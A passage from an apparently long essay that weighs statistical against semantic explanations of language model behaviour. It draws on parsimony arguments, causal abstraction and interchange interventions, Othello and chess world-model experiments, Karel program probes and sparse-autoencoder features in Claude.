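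Nobody can compute the shortest description of a network exactly, so DeMoss and colleagues estimated its length from the size of a compressed file. Most of the detail in a network's parameters is random noise left over from training. They removed as much detail from the parameters as they could without changing the network's performance by more than a set amount, then compressed the result. The estimated complexity rose as the networks memorised their examples and fell as they learned the general rule. The number of parameters stayed the same throughout, so a large network can carry out a simple procedure.

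Beckmann and Queloz argue against the view that language models understand nothing, which they call "the most parsimonious explanation" at the start of their paper. They think that if models only matched superficial patterns, it would be hard to explain why a network would discard many memorised answers for something more compact. They argue that the network that learned to add on a loop has a basic form of "principled understanding", because it has found the principle that connects the separate sums.

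The experiment is strong evidence that training can produce a general rule instead of a table, but it is weaker evidence about language, because English doesn't follow one exact rule as modular addition does. Also, Nanda and colleagues found grokking only when they penalised large parameters, which pushes a network to drop whatever it doesn't need. Without such a penalty, DeMoss and colleagues' networks stayed complex and never learned the rule. And like a pocket calculator, a network that has learned to add might meet the Functioning Criterion for numerals without understanding anything about money or apples.

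Large language models also seem to keep many of their shortcuts. To add 36 and 59, one version of Claude estimates that the answer is around 92, separately works out that it ends in 5, and combines the two results to get 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms and compare a model's output to the verdict of a huge committee whose members vary greatly in expertise. They conclude that models lack the human drive for parsimony. If they are right, models are not simple, so the simplest explanation of a model's behaviour may well be false, whether it is statistical or semantic.

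### Other people, animals and machines

Titus uses parsimony to argue for minds as well as against them. She thinks it is why we should believe that other people have minds, since the view that only one person has a mind is not the simplest. Similarly, researchers tried to explain animal behaviour without attributing any understanding to animals, but these explanations often failed. Titus wants stronger behavioural evidence before attributing understanding to animals built very differently from us, such as octopuses.

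Part of this argument relies on shared ancestry. Biologists prefer family trees that require fewer changes, so they infer that the common ancestor of all birds had wings. Otherwise, wings would have had to evolve many times. The primatologist Frans de Waal argued similarly that if people comfort their young out of empathy, chimpanzees that comfort theirs probably feel it too. Sober accepts that such reasoning can make chimpanzee empathy more plausible, but not that it makes empathy highly probable.

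One of Titus's three reasons for treating machines differently is that they share no ancestry with us. This removes a reason to credit machines with understanding, without giving a reason to deny that they have any. Our common ancestors with octopuses lived so long ago that the case for octopus minds rests mainly on their behaviour, and biologists have not concluded from this that octopuses lack minds. *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) notes that researchers now study cognition in bees and even in slime moulds, which have no neurons, and proposes that AI researchers learn from the methods used in this work.

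Her second reason is that we see so little of what chat programs do. This argument was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because models now also write and run programs to solve problems. Even in 2023, models could show a wide range of behaviour through text alone. As *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* recounts, Descartes thought that using words appropriately in endlessly varied circumstances was the one reliable outward sign of thought, and that no machine could do it.

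The third reason is that people readily see minds where there are none. In one experiment that Titus cites, people were more inclined to credit robots with minds when the robots moved quickly. This is a good reason to distrust our impressions of a chatbot, but it has little bearing on experiments that change a network's activations and measure the effect. People also make the opposite mistake, which de Waal named "anthropodenial": refusing to credit animals with humanlike abilities whatever the evidence. Gilestro, in *The Mimicry Trap*, gives the example of bumblebees that watched another bee roll a ball to a target for a reward. When their turn came, they rolled the nearest ball instead of copying the one they had seen moved, yet sceptics still put such behaviour down to reflex. (Gilestro's own laboratory studies insect cognition, and he acknowledges that he has a stake in the question.)

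Titus has a better reason than these, which is that language models learned from human writing. When a model writes as a person might, its training already explains some of the resemblance. An octopus that opens a jar hasn't learned from descriptions of people opening jars, so if it solves the problem as a person might, a similar ability is a natural explanation. This difference does justify asking for more evidence from a language model than from an animal that behaves equally well. How much more depends on how far the behaviour goes beyond what the model could have copied.

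### Is understanding itself the unnecessary addition?

Gilestro uses Ockham's razor against the sceptics. Saying that a system only mimics intelligence implies that it lacks some property that would make its performance genuine. If sceptics can't say what observable difference this property would make, he argues, they are adding an unnecessary entity, like phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed escaped from burning things.

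He puts the argument in terms of probability. Let B be the evidence from a system's behaviour, N the evidence from its internal workings, and E the supposed essence of real understanding. If E makes no difference to either kind of evidence, then

P(B, N | E) = P(B, N | not E),

and no observation can change the probability of E. Someone who starts out 10% confident that a machine really understands will still be 10% confident after any experiment.

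Gilestro accepts unobservable things that help to explain or predict what we observe. Electrons qualify because they explain many different observations, and mental states qualify because they help to predict what people will do. A sceptic can answer his objection by stating in advance what evidence would distinguish a system that has the missing property from one that lacks it. He limits his conclusion to intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals flexibly in many settings, and leaves the question of consciousness open.

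This argument is not quite fair to the sceptic if it is about the number of entities. Both sides believe that people understand language. The sceptic says that machines lack something people have, and denying that machines have it doesn't add an entity to the world. The sceptic does need to justify the claim that people and machines differ in this way. Gilestro's point about probability is stronger, because it applies to any supposed difference that no evidence could reveal.

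The Functioning Criterion largely escapes this charge. Titus requires the contents of a system's states to explain how it works, rather than requiring a hidden essence, and this can make a difference that experiments could detect. Williams's proposed experiment on capital cities is designed to detect such a difference. Titus applies the criterion to both people and machines, and she allows that interventions on a network could show that it meets the criterion.

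The statistical explanation would no longer escape this objection if its defenders answered every positive result by proposing a subtler word pattern. For example, if a model passed Williams's test, a sceptic might reply that it was following a statistical trace of the real capitals in its training text. If that trace always matched the capitals, whatever the researchers did, the two explanations would predict the same results, and "real" sensitivity to meaning would add nothing to the predictions, just like Gilestro's E. To prevent this, a sceptic has to specify the rival word pattern before the experiment, precisely enough that the results could rule it out.

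## Whether a causal model of meaning must beat a simpler rival

Researchers need to examine how a network works, as well as what it writes, to compare an explanation based on meaning with one based on word patterns. A leading method is causal abstraction, which tests whether a network carries out a simpler causal model. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory behind it as a safeguard against "just-so" stories, explanations that sound plausible but have nothing to do with what happens inside the network. Titus calls the method promising, but says that a causal model that credits a network with meanings must explain the network better than a simpler rival does.

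### Swapping part of a computation

Researchers first write down a causal model, a small set of variables and rules that might describe how the network reaches its answers. They then match each variable to a part of the network, such as some of the activations in one layer. Finally, they intervene on that part and check whether the output changes as the causal model predicts.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains these steps with a network that adds three numbers. Suppose the hypothesis is that the network computes (a + b) + c and stores a + b at a particular location. Researchers test this with an interchange intervention, in which they run the network on a base input and a source input, then copy the activations at that location from the source run into the base run. If the base input is 1, 2, 3, the network normally answers 6. If the source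 input is 4, 5, 9, the copied activations should hold 4 + 5 = 9, and the network should now answer 9 + 3 = 12.

A single swap is weak evidence, because a location that holds something else may give the same answer:

| What the location holds | Answer with source 4, 5, 9 | Answer with source 4, 5, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 15 | 12 |
| c alone | 12 | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

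A location that holds only c would also produce 12 in the swap with 4, 5, 9, and one that holds b + c would also produce 12 in the swap with 4, 5, 6. Of these four possibilities, only a + b predicts 12 in both swaps.

Researchers therefore run many swaps and calculate the interchange accuracy, which is the share of swaps whose result the causal model predicts correctly. A swap is informative only if it should change the answer. With the source input 2, 1, 8, for example, a + b is 3 in both runs, so the predicted answer is still 6. That prediction would be correct even if the swapped location had no effect on the answer.

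Geiger and colleagues also describe a small adding network in which one neuron always equals a + b but no later step reads it. A probe could recover the sum from this neuron perfectly. A swap would leave the answer at 6, showing that the network doesn't use the neuron.

### BERT and the bakers

Their main experiment tested whether BERT works out how two sentences are related by comparing them part by part. A program generated the sentences from a template, using "every", "some", "no" and "not every" along with nouns, verbs, optional adjectives and adverbs, and negation. For instance, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". In other pairs, the first sentence entails the second, or neither relation holds.

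Geiger and colleagues used the hardest version of this task, in which the training examples contain just enough information for a simple symbolic program to work out all the other examples. After training on 500,000 examples, BERT answered 88.5% of new ones correctly. A BiLSTM, an older type of network, learned its training examples almost perfectly but scored 46.3% on new ones.

The causal model first compares the two nouns in matching positions, then the noun phrases that contain them, and finally the whole sentences. For example, it would identify "stale bread" as narrower than "bread" and use this relation to determine how the sentences are related. For each of these intermediate relations, Geiger and colleagues looked for a location in the network that held it. They swapped activations between every pair of 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly, which meant a million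 swaps per location.

They did not expect the causal model to predict every swap, so they looked for the largest group of examples within which it correctly predicted all the swaps, in both directions. For almost every intermediate relation, they found a substantial group in BERT and a much smaller one in the BiLSTM. The method was also more selective than probing. For the relation between the two objects, such as "stale bread" and "bread", probes detected the information at nearly every location tested, while the swaps identified only a few locations where BERT used it.

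This is evidence that BERT follows the causal model on some examples, but the fit looks better than it is because Geiger and colleagues chose the groups after seeing which swaps succeeded, and a group needed only one pair whose swap should have changed the answer. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020), which reports an earlier experiment on BERT, found groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples, each with many swaps that did change the answer. Neither experiment shows what BERT does with the examples outside the groups.

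### Potts's proposal

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist who worked on the 2021 experiment, proposed in a 2022 talk that such analyses could show that a model understands language. As Titus recounts the proposal, researchers would have to find internal states with the right contents and show that the network tends to move between them in ways that respect those contents. She agrees that this might help to show that a model meets the Functioning Criterion, because meanings would then be among the causes of what the model does.

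Potts is more optimistic than she is about what such research will find. In *Chris Potts*, a 2023 interview with Luohan Academy, he described language models as "on the road to true understanding". He said he wants to look inside them because behavioural tests, however many a model passes, cannot guarantee what it will do with new inputs.

Titus objects that the BERT experiment can't support a general conclusion about language models, because the researchers trained this BERT on labelled examples to detect a certain semantic structure. Finding that structure afterwards doesn't show that a network would develop it by learning to predict text. GPT-3, for example, had no such training, and nobody could label every semantic property that a general chatbot would need.

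The details of the experiment make this objection stronger than she realised. A program produced the labels, not human labellers as she says, and it applied the same logic that Geiger and colleagues then looked for inside BERT. For each pair of sentences, they also trained BERT on eleven extra examples made from the pair's parts and labelled with the relation between those parts. When they left these examples out, BERT's accuracy fell from 88.5% to 54.5%. The training had therefore given BERT the correct values of the variables that they later found in it.

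Labels can't be the whole explanation, though, because the BiLSTM was trained on the same ones and showed much less of the structure. BERT's earlier training on a large amount of ordinary text may have made the difference, since the BiLSTM started from random parameters. But the two networks also have different designs, so training a BERT from random parameters on the same labels would help to separate these explanations.

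The objection also concerns how BERT came to work as it does, whereas the Functioning Criterion concerns only how BERT works. If labelled training gave BERT states whose contents explain its answers, BERT meets the criterion for this narrow set of sentences. Titus suspects it would still be too specialised to understand anything.

### One inference, two causal models

Her other objection would apply even to a network trained only on ordinary text. Word patterns correlate closely with meaning, so a causal model built from word patterns might predict the results of the swaps as well as a semantic one. She concludes that a semantic model must do better than one based on "a motivated, more parsimonious interpretation".

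An invented example shows how researchers could make this comparison. Suppose a network judges whether conclusions follow, and it correctly accepts both of these:

- Base: Rex is not a dog, so Rex is not a poodle.
- Source: This is a tulip, so this is a flower.

A semantic model of the network has a variable for whether the first noun is narrower or broader in meaning than the second, and another for whether the sentences contain "not". The conclusion follows if the first noun is narrower, but if the sentences contain "not", the first noun must be broader instead.

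A word-pattern model scores a conclusion only by how often people write similar conclusions after similar premises, and it accepts the conclusion if the score is high. Suppose the score happens to be high for every valid inference in the test and low for every invalid one, so that both models give the same answers.

The researchers now find a location that might hold either the relation between the nouns or the score, and copy its activations from the source into the base:

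| | Semantic model | Word-pattern model |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the base | Broader | High |
| Value in the source | Narrower | High |
| Answer before the swap | Follows | Follows |
| Predicted answer after the swap | Does not follow | Follows |

On the semantic model, the swap keeps the base's "not" but gives it a narrower first noun, which produces a bad inference like "Rex is not a poodle, so Rex is not a dog". On the word-pattern model, the swap replaces one high score with another, so nothing changes. The two models therefore give different results for this swap, although they agree about every ordinary input.

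If the network changed its answer, that would count against this word-pattern model but not against every word-pattern model. The location might instead record whether the first noun tends to come before the second in phrases like "tulips and other flowers". A model with this variable would predict the same change as the semantic model. To test it, researchers could define a new word in the text, such as "a blick is a kind of tulip", and use an inference about blicks as the source. "Blick" has not appeared in such phrases, so the network would have to get the relation from the definition.

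The BERT experiment could not make even a basic comparison of this kind for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. Whenever two different nouns occupy matching positions in its sentences, their meanings are unrelated, and the same holds for the other three kinds of word. "Has the same meaning" and "is the same word" therefore always have the same value. Causal models using either variable make the same predictions about swaps, so no swap between these sentences could favour one model over the other. Separating them would require pairs of different words with the same meaning, such as "sofa" and "couch", and the data contain none.

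Titus's demand for comparison with a simpler rival is reasonable here, because a simple word-matching rule fits part of the evidence perfectly. Words like "every" and "some" are harder for this rule, because they differ but have a definite logical relation. A table of the sixteen possible pairs could supply these relations, but the network would still have to combine them correctly with the rest of the sentence.

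### Who has to write the rival?

Titus holds that those who defend the semantic explanation must compare it with rival explanations. But as the previous section argued, researchers can test a rival only if someone specifies it in advance.

She says only that the variables in a rival model of BERT would mainly reflect processes driven by statistics about which words occur together. She doesn't specify the variables, their possible values or the rules that connect them, so her description can't be used to predict the result of any swap.

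Her word "motivated" suggests a fair way to divide the work. A rival is motivated if there is some independent reason to expect the network to have learned it, such as a shortcut in the training data. The rule about matching words meets this standard. The people who build a dataset are well placed to notice such shortcuts, so they should test the obvious ones. If the semantic model still predicts the results of the swaps better, a sceptic who isn't persuaded should have to specify the model they prefer, so that it can be tested in the same way.

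### Trading fit against simplicity

Even when both models are written out, parsimony doesn't settle which is better. The simplest model of the adding network has no intermediate variables and gives the answer as a + b + c. It is right about every input, and it can't fail a swap because it makes no predictions about swaps, but it doesn't explain how the network adds. A fair comparison therefore has to use models that predict the results of the same interventions.

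Suppose a semantic model predicts 920 out of 1,000 swaps correctly and a simpler word-pattern model predicts 880. There is no agreed way to decide whether four percentage points justify an extra variable. But the difference may be clearer on the swaps where the models' predictions differ, which are the ones that bear on the dispute. If each swap has only two possible answers and the models make the same prediction for 900 of them, the semantic model gets 70 of the other 100 right and the word-pattern model gets 30.

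Researchers can also fix both models in advance and test them on new words and new kinds of sentences. If the extra variable only helped the semantic model fit accidents in the original examples, that model's advantage should disappear.

### Many explanations of one network

More than one causal model may predict every swap correctly. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. A network could do this in many ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it could check separately whether only the first is 1 and whether only the second is 1.

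The researchers wrote down two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with an interchange accuracy of 100%. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own and then interpreting the neurons in them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

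The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match. But networks that had to learn several logical operations at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four operations.

It is unclear how far this applies to language models. Apart from the random noise the researchers added, XOR has only four inputs, so few swaps can distinguish one algorithm from another. Language has far more inputs, so there are many more chances to find a swap on which two explanations disagree, but language models are also much larger. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might disappear at that scale, but argue that anyone who thinks it does needs to show why.

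They also doubt that simplicity can decide between the explanations. It seems arbitrary to reject a completely different explanation of a network because it involves one more neuron, and in their experiments no single explanation was the simplest. This is a problem for Titus, who relies on simplicity to choose between explanations that fit. But it doesn't help her opponents, because a semantic model with a perfect score might also be one of thousands that fit.

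Having several perfect explanations matters here only if one refers to meanings and another refers only to words. If two explanations just place the same variable in different neurons, their disagreement has no bearing on whether the network understands. Méloux and colleagues discuss accepting several explanations as long as each helps people predict and control the network. That may be enough for an engineer, but applying the Functioning Criterion requires knowing which properties best explain what the network does. Méloux and colleagues also discuss stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to give a causal justification for leaving out any part of the network.

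### When the matching does the work

Larger networks often spread one variable over many neurons, so copying a few neurons would not copy the variable. Researchers instead use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activations into a new list of numbers. They copy some of these numbers from the source to the base and then convert the list back into activations. In distributed alignment search, a common method, they train the map so that the swaps produce the answers the causal model predicts.

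Like a powerful probe, a powerful map can learn the task itself. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, researchers can match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves the task, with perfect interchange accuracy. The proof makes four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
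- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in a suitable order, to match the steps of the algorithm.

Roughly, the result holds because the activations still contain all the information in the input. A complicated enough map can use it to compute the answer the algorithm would give after a swap, then produce activations that lead the network to that answer. The researchers then attribute to the network a computation that the map performed.

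Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with a task about names. The correct next word after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" is "Juana". Their causal model had one variable, the order in which the names recurred. With a flexible map, it reached an interchange accuracy of 100% on language models that had random parameters and had learned nothing.

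The maps did much worse on names that were not used to train them. The theorem guarantees that a perfect match exists, but not that anyone can learn it from limited examples or that it will work on new ones. Sutter and colleagues therefore regard generalisation to new inputs as crucial. Testing maps on untrained networks is another useful check, because a high score on a trained network means little if the same kind of map does equally well on an untrained one.

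The most common restriction allows only linear maps, such as rotations, which can mix activations but can't carry out complicated calculations. In the task with names, linear maps came close to a perfect score only after the network was fully trained. The restriction assumes that networks store their variables in a linear form. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a large pretrained language model storing a causal variable in a non-linear form, although small networks sometimes do. This partly supports the assumption, but researchers who use only linear maps are unlikely to find exceptions.

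For more flexible maps, Sutter and colleagues suggest weighing accuracy against the map's complexity, but they know of no principled way to do it. The same problem affects any comparison between a semantic model and its rival, which is unfair if one model gets a more flexible map than the other. Even a causal model with only two variables isn't a simple explanation if it needs an enormous map to connect it to the network.

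### The method in late 2026

Linear maps can also mislead. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, imagine a language model that chooses "is" or "are" depending on whether the subject is singular or plural. They add a neuron that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no effect on what the model writes. A linear map can still make the subject's gender appear to control the verb.

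Some invented numbers show how. Let the first activation be the unused neuron, with −2 for a man and 2 for a woman. Let the second be −1 for a singular subject and 1 for a plural one, and suppose that the model writes "are" whenever the second is positive. The map converts the two activations into their sum and their difference, and the researchers swap only the sum:

| | Gender | Number | Sum | Difference | Verb |
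|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base: "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 | −3 | −1 | is |
| Source: "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 | 1 | 3 | is |
| Base after the swap | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | are |

Both subjects are singular, so the model would normally output "is" for each. After the swap, the sum is 1 and the difference is still −1. These convert back to 0 and 1, so the model outputs "are". The map has moved information from a neuron that doesn't affect the model's output into one that does.

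The parasite features that Sutter and colleagues describe need only a direction in the activations that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, even if the network itself never connects the two. They found such features in real language models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using distributed alignment search with linear maps. They conclude that a faithful explanation must predict the effects of interventions, but that correct predictions do not prove an explanation faithful.

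Parasite features matter for the dispute about understanding because they depend on information that a network carries but doesn't use. A variable for "narrower in meaning" might seem to control a network's inferences even though the network reaches its answers in some other way. High interchange accuracy would then be misleading even if nobody had proposed a rival model.

One possible safeguard is to search for a variable that the network should not have, such as one that makes the verb depend on the subject's gender. If the search finds this variable as easily as the semantic one, the semantic result is poor evidence. Another safeguard is to require each variable in the causal model to have its own separate part of the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable.

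Researchers have not yet agreed on which of these checks a causal explanation must pass. *Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a common framework for evaluating claims about how networks work and describes the field's standards as still evolving. For now, high interchange accuracy is more convincing if the researchers also report how flexible their map was, how it performed on new inputs and untrained networks, and which rival models they tried.

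## Experiments that test the two explanations against each other

The two explanations are easier to test on board games and simple programs than on English. A list of moves is a text, and the position on the board is what that text is about. The rules determine the position after every move, so researchers know the correct position and can check whether a network tracks it or only tracks which moves tend to follow which.

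### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Every move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. A record of a game lists only the squares where the players put their discs. A person would have to reconstruct the position from this record to work out which moves are legal.

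In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on records of 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each square was a token. Nothing in the data showed that there was a board, which squares were next to each other or what the rules were. On new games, the network's most likely next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training.

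Memorizing games can't explain this, because the network did almost as well when its training left out a quarter of possible games. But it might have relied on subtler patterns in the order of moves, so Li and colleagues also looked inside it.

A non-linear probe misclassified as few as 1.7% of the squares, while the same kind of probe trained on an untrained network misclassified about 26%. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that such a probe may compute the board position itself rather than read it from the network. The comparison with the untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because training might lead the network to represent the moves in a way that makes the position easier to compute.

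The interventions are stronger evidence. Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe read one square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves in the altered position. If eight moves were legal, they took the network's top eight predictions and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

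Half of these tests used positions that no legal game can reach, and the network made almost no errors. This result is hard to explain by the order of moves alone, because no possible game shows which moves follow such a position.

In 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler way to read the board from the model's activations (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*). Linear probes had been only about 75% accurate at telling black discs from white. Accuracy rose to 99.6% when the probes instead had to tell the discs of the player about to move from the opponent's. This makes sense because the same rule then applies on every turn. Since a linear probe can compute very little, the result also makes it less likely that the probe worked out the board state itself. The researchers could change a disc in the model's representation of the board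 just by adding the matching direction to the activations.

| Change to the board inside the network | Errors without the change | Errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc, reachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Flip a disc, unreachable position (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc by adding a direction (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |
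| The same method, second half of the game (Nanda and colleagues) | 1.99 | 0.11 |

The parasite features described in the previous section, which make a network appear to use a variable it doesn't use, seem less likely to explain these results. Switching "is" to "are" requires one change to the output, whereas these interventions produced nearly the whole set of legal moves for a new position, in a thousand different games.

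Results from the second half of the game favour the sceptic more. From about the thirtieth move, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the full position could first be read. As the board fills up, each empty square becomes more likely to be a legal move, so Nanda and colleagues suggest that a shortcut may be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has certain neighbours. Yet changing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions. The network seems to use both this representation and shortcuts, so each hypothesis may be partly right.

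### What later work on Othello added

These experiments are from 2022 and 2023. In 2024, researchers who examined the network's internals found that it computes the state of the board from many local rules. One rule is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, then B4, C4 and D4 probably belong to that player. The rule doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and when it is wrong, as it sometimes is, other rules correct it. The internal board still affects the network's predictions, but the network doesn't compute it with the short general rule that a person would learn.

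In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models, including LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every model predicted an illegal next move less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. Models first trained on ordinary text mostly did worse than models trained only on Othello games.

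Yuan and Søgaard also found that a linear map could match the activations of one model to those of another, in some cases with 99% accuracy. They regard this as better evidence than probes, and as a counterexample to the view that a system trained only on symbols can't connect them to anything. But two networks trained on the same games might resemble each other because they had learned the same patterns of moves.

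The same doubt applies to part of *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026), which trained networks on two games at once. In one pair, the games had the same rules, but the second scrambled the names of the squares. The directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated, with a cosine similarity of about 0.03. A single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Chawla and colleagues conclude that the network had learned something more abstract than the tokens. However, renaming the squares preserves every pattern in the order of moves, so a network that tracked only these patterns might show the same match.

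Another of their experiments is harder to explain that way. They combined ordinary Othello with a game in which trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour and a player may move next to any of their own discs. The order of moves follows quite different patterns in this game, but the directions that encoded the board in ordinary Othello could change the network's predictions in it almost as well as the game's own directions. The network had apparently used the fact that the two games share a board.

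*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured how closely Othello-GPT follows the rules over a whole game. It added up the probability the model gave to all illegal moves, rather than checking only the model's top prediction. This total grew during the game and reached 7.1% at the fifty-eighth move. Linear probes on the activations could also detect whether a move had broken a rule, and which one. The paper leaves open whether the network uses this information.

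### Games that people play to win

Random games differ from ordinary text because people choose words for a purpose. Human players similarly choose moves to win, and a network trained on their games may learn which moves are popular without learning which are legal. Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 140,000 games between human players. Its top prediction was an illegal move 5.17% of the time, and their best probe gave the wrong state for 9.4% of the board's squares.

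*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) gave both networks harder tests. Different openings can lead to the same position, and a network that tracks the position should then predict the same next moves. The network trained on random games usually did, but the one trained on human games mostly did not. When the researchers forced each network to continue from legal moves it would not have predicted, the first still produced nearly perfect games, while the second failed immediately.

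This supports the Statistical Hypothesis for networks trained on human games, though the comparison isn't quite fair, because there were over a hundred times as many random games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used more data for chess in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*. They trained 24 networks, some on as many as 16 million human games. The networks trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time on ordinary test games.

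Balogh and Jelasity then played each network against an opponent that always moved legally but chose the moves most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent provoked illegal moves from all 24 networks. Against the network trained on 16 million human games with ordinary next-token prediction, it succeeded in about 38% of games that began with familiar openings and 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. More data had made the network reliable in familiar positions but had not taught it the rules.

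They also found little sign that the networks used the board that probes could read from them. When an opponent tried to make this board inaccurate, the networks trained on the most data did make some illegal moves. But more than four in five of these moves were illegal even on the board that the probe read, so the network had the information it needed to avoid them.

The probes read the last layer, just before the network produces its move, but a chess network might use the board in its middle layers and no longer need it by then. In Othello-GPT, the board is easier to read one layer before the last, and the interventions worked by changing several layers. No similar explanation accounts for the illegal moves, which show that these networks don't reliably follow the rules of chess.

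### Programs for a robot

The robot-instruction experiment that MIT News described is the most direct attempt to rule out the simpler explanation. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) used Karel, a programming language for beginners in which a robot moves around a grid. The programs combined five instructions: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

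Each training text contained five pairs of grids, showing the robot's surroundings before and after a program ran, followed by the program. The texts never showed the grids while the program was running. After training on 500,000 of these texts, the network was given five new pairs of grids at a time, and in 92.4% of cases it wrote a program that produced all five results.

Jin and Rinard trained probes to read the robot's direction, its position and whether it was facing an obstacle at each step of the program the network was writing. For the current step, a linear probe scored 63.2% and the most powerful probe 82.3%. During the second half of training, these scores closely tracked the network's growing ability to write correct programs.

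To check that the probes weren't working all this out from a record of the instructions, Jin and Rinard trained new ones on the same activations after changing what the instructions meant, as described earlier. In the "flipped" version, left and right swap places. In the "scrambled" version, "turn right" means "move", "move" means "turn left", and the other instructions change too. For a robot that starts out facing north, with nothing in its way, the results might be:

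| Program | Normal meanings | Flipped | Scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn right, move, move | Two squares east, facing east | Two squares west, facing west | One square north, facing south |

If the activations held the robot's actual situation and not just such a record, the new meanings should be harder to read, and the scrambled ones hardest. They were:

| Probe | Normal meanings | Flipped | Scrambled |
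|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

The most powerful probe lost only 1.7 points on the flipped meanings and 6.2 on the scrambled ones, so it may have done much of the interpreting of the instructions itself. But if the model had only recorded the instructions, it would be hard to explain why every probe did worse.

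The drop could have another explanation. The network's input includes the grids that result from the normal meanings, so its activations probably carry information about where the robot ends up. That would help a probe predict the robot's normal positions along the way, but not its positions under the scrambled meanings. A further test could replace these grids with misleading ones while keeping the program the same.

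The experiment also changes the meanings of the instructions, not the network. It therefore supports the claim that the network carries information about the robot, beyond a list of instructions, but not that this information helps cause what the network writes. The Functioning Criterion requires this causal role, and the Othello interventions provide evidence of it for a simpler world.

### Looking inside large models

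In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found the bridge-related state mentioned earlier by searching Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then in public use. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-describes activations as combinations of a few items from a very large set. They found millions of these items, which they call features.

The researchers checked what most strongly activated a feature that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge and found only that bridge, which ruled out the feature standing for bridges in general or for famous landmarks. When they amplified the feature, the model described itself as the bridge.

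Beckmann and Queloz describe other features that respond to related inputs with few words in common. One responds to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes. Another, found in 2025, responds to mentions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley, and to computer code that draws an eye.

These findings rule out a model that tracks only particular words, but Titus's hypothesis is broader. Her statistics include the probability that an image goes with a caption, and people often use the words for bridges and eyes near such pictures and symbols. A feature might therefore represent everything that occurs in the same contexts as the bridge, and amplifying it could have the same effect.

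In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". In another test, the model had to write the second line of a rhyming couplet. Features for the rhyming word "rabbit" were active before the model began the line, and when the researchers suppressed them, it ended the line with a different rhyming word.

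If the model had simply stored a sentence about Dallas and Austin, replacing Texas should not have produced the capital of California. A word-by-word explanation also does not fit the couplet well, since the last word influenced the ones before it. But a sceptic can describe the Dallas result as a chain of associations, from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin". To distinguish this from knowledge of places, researchers would need cases where the usual associations lead to the wrong answer, as in Williams's proposed experiment with capitals.

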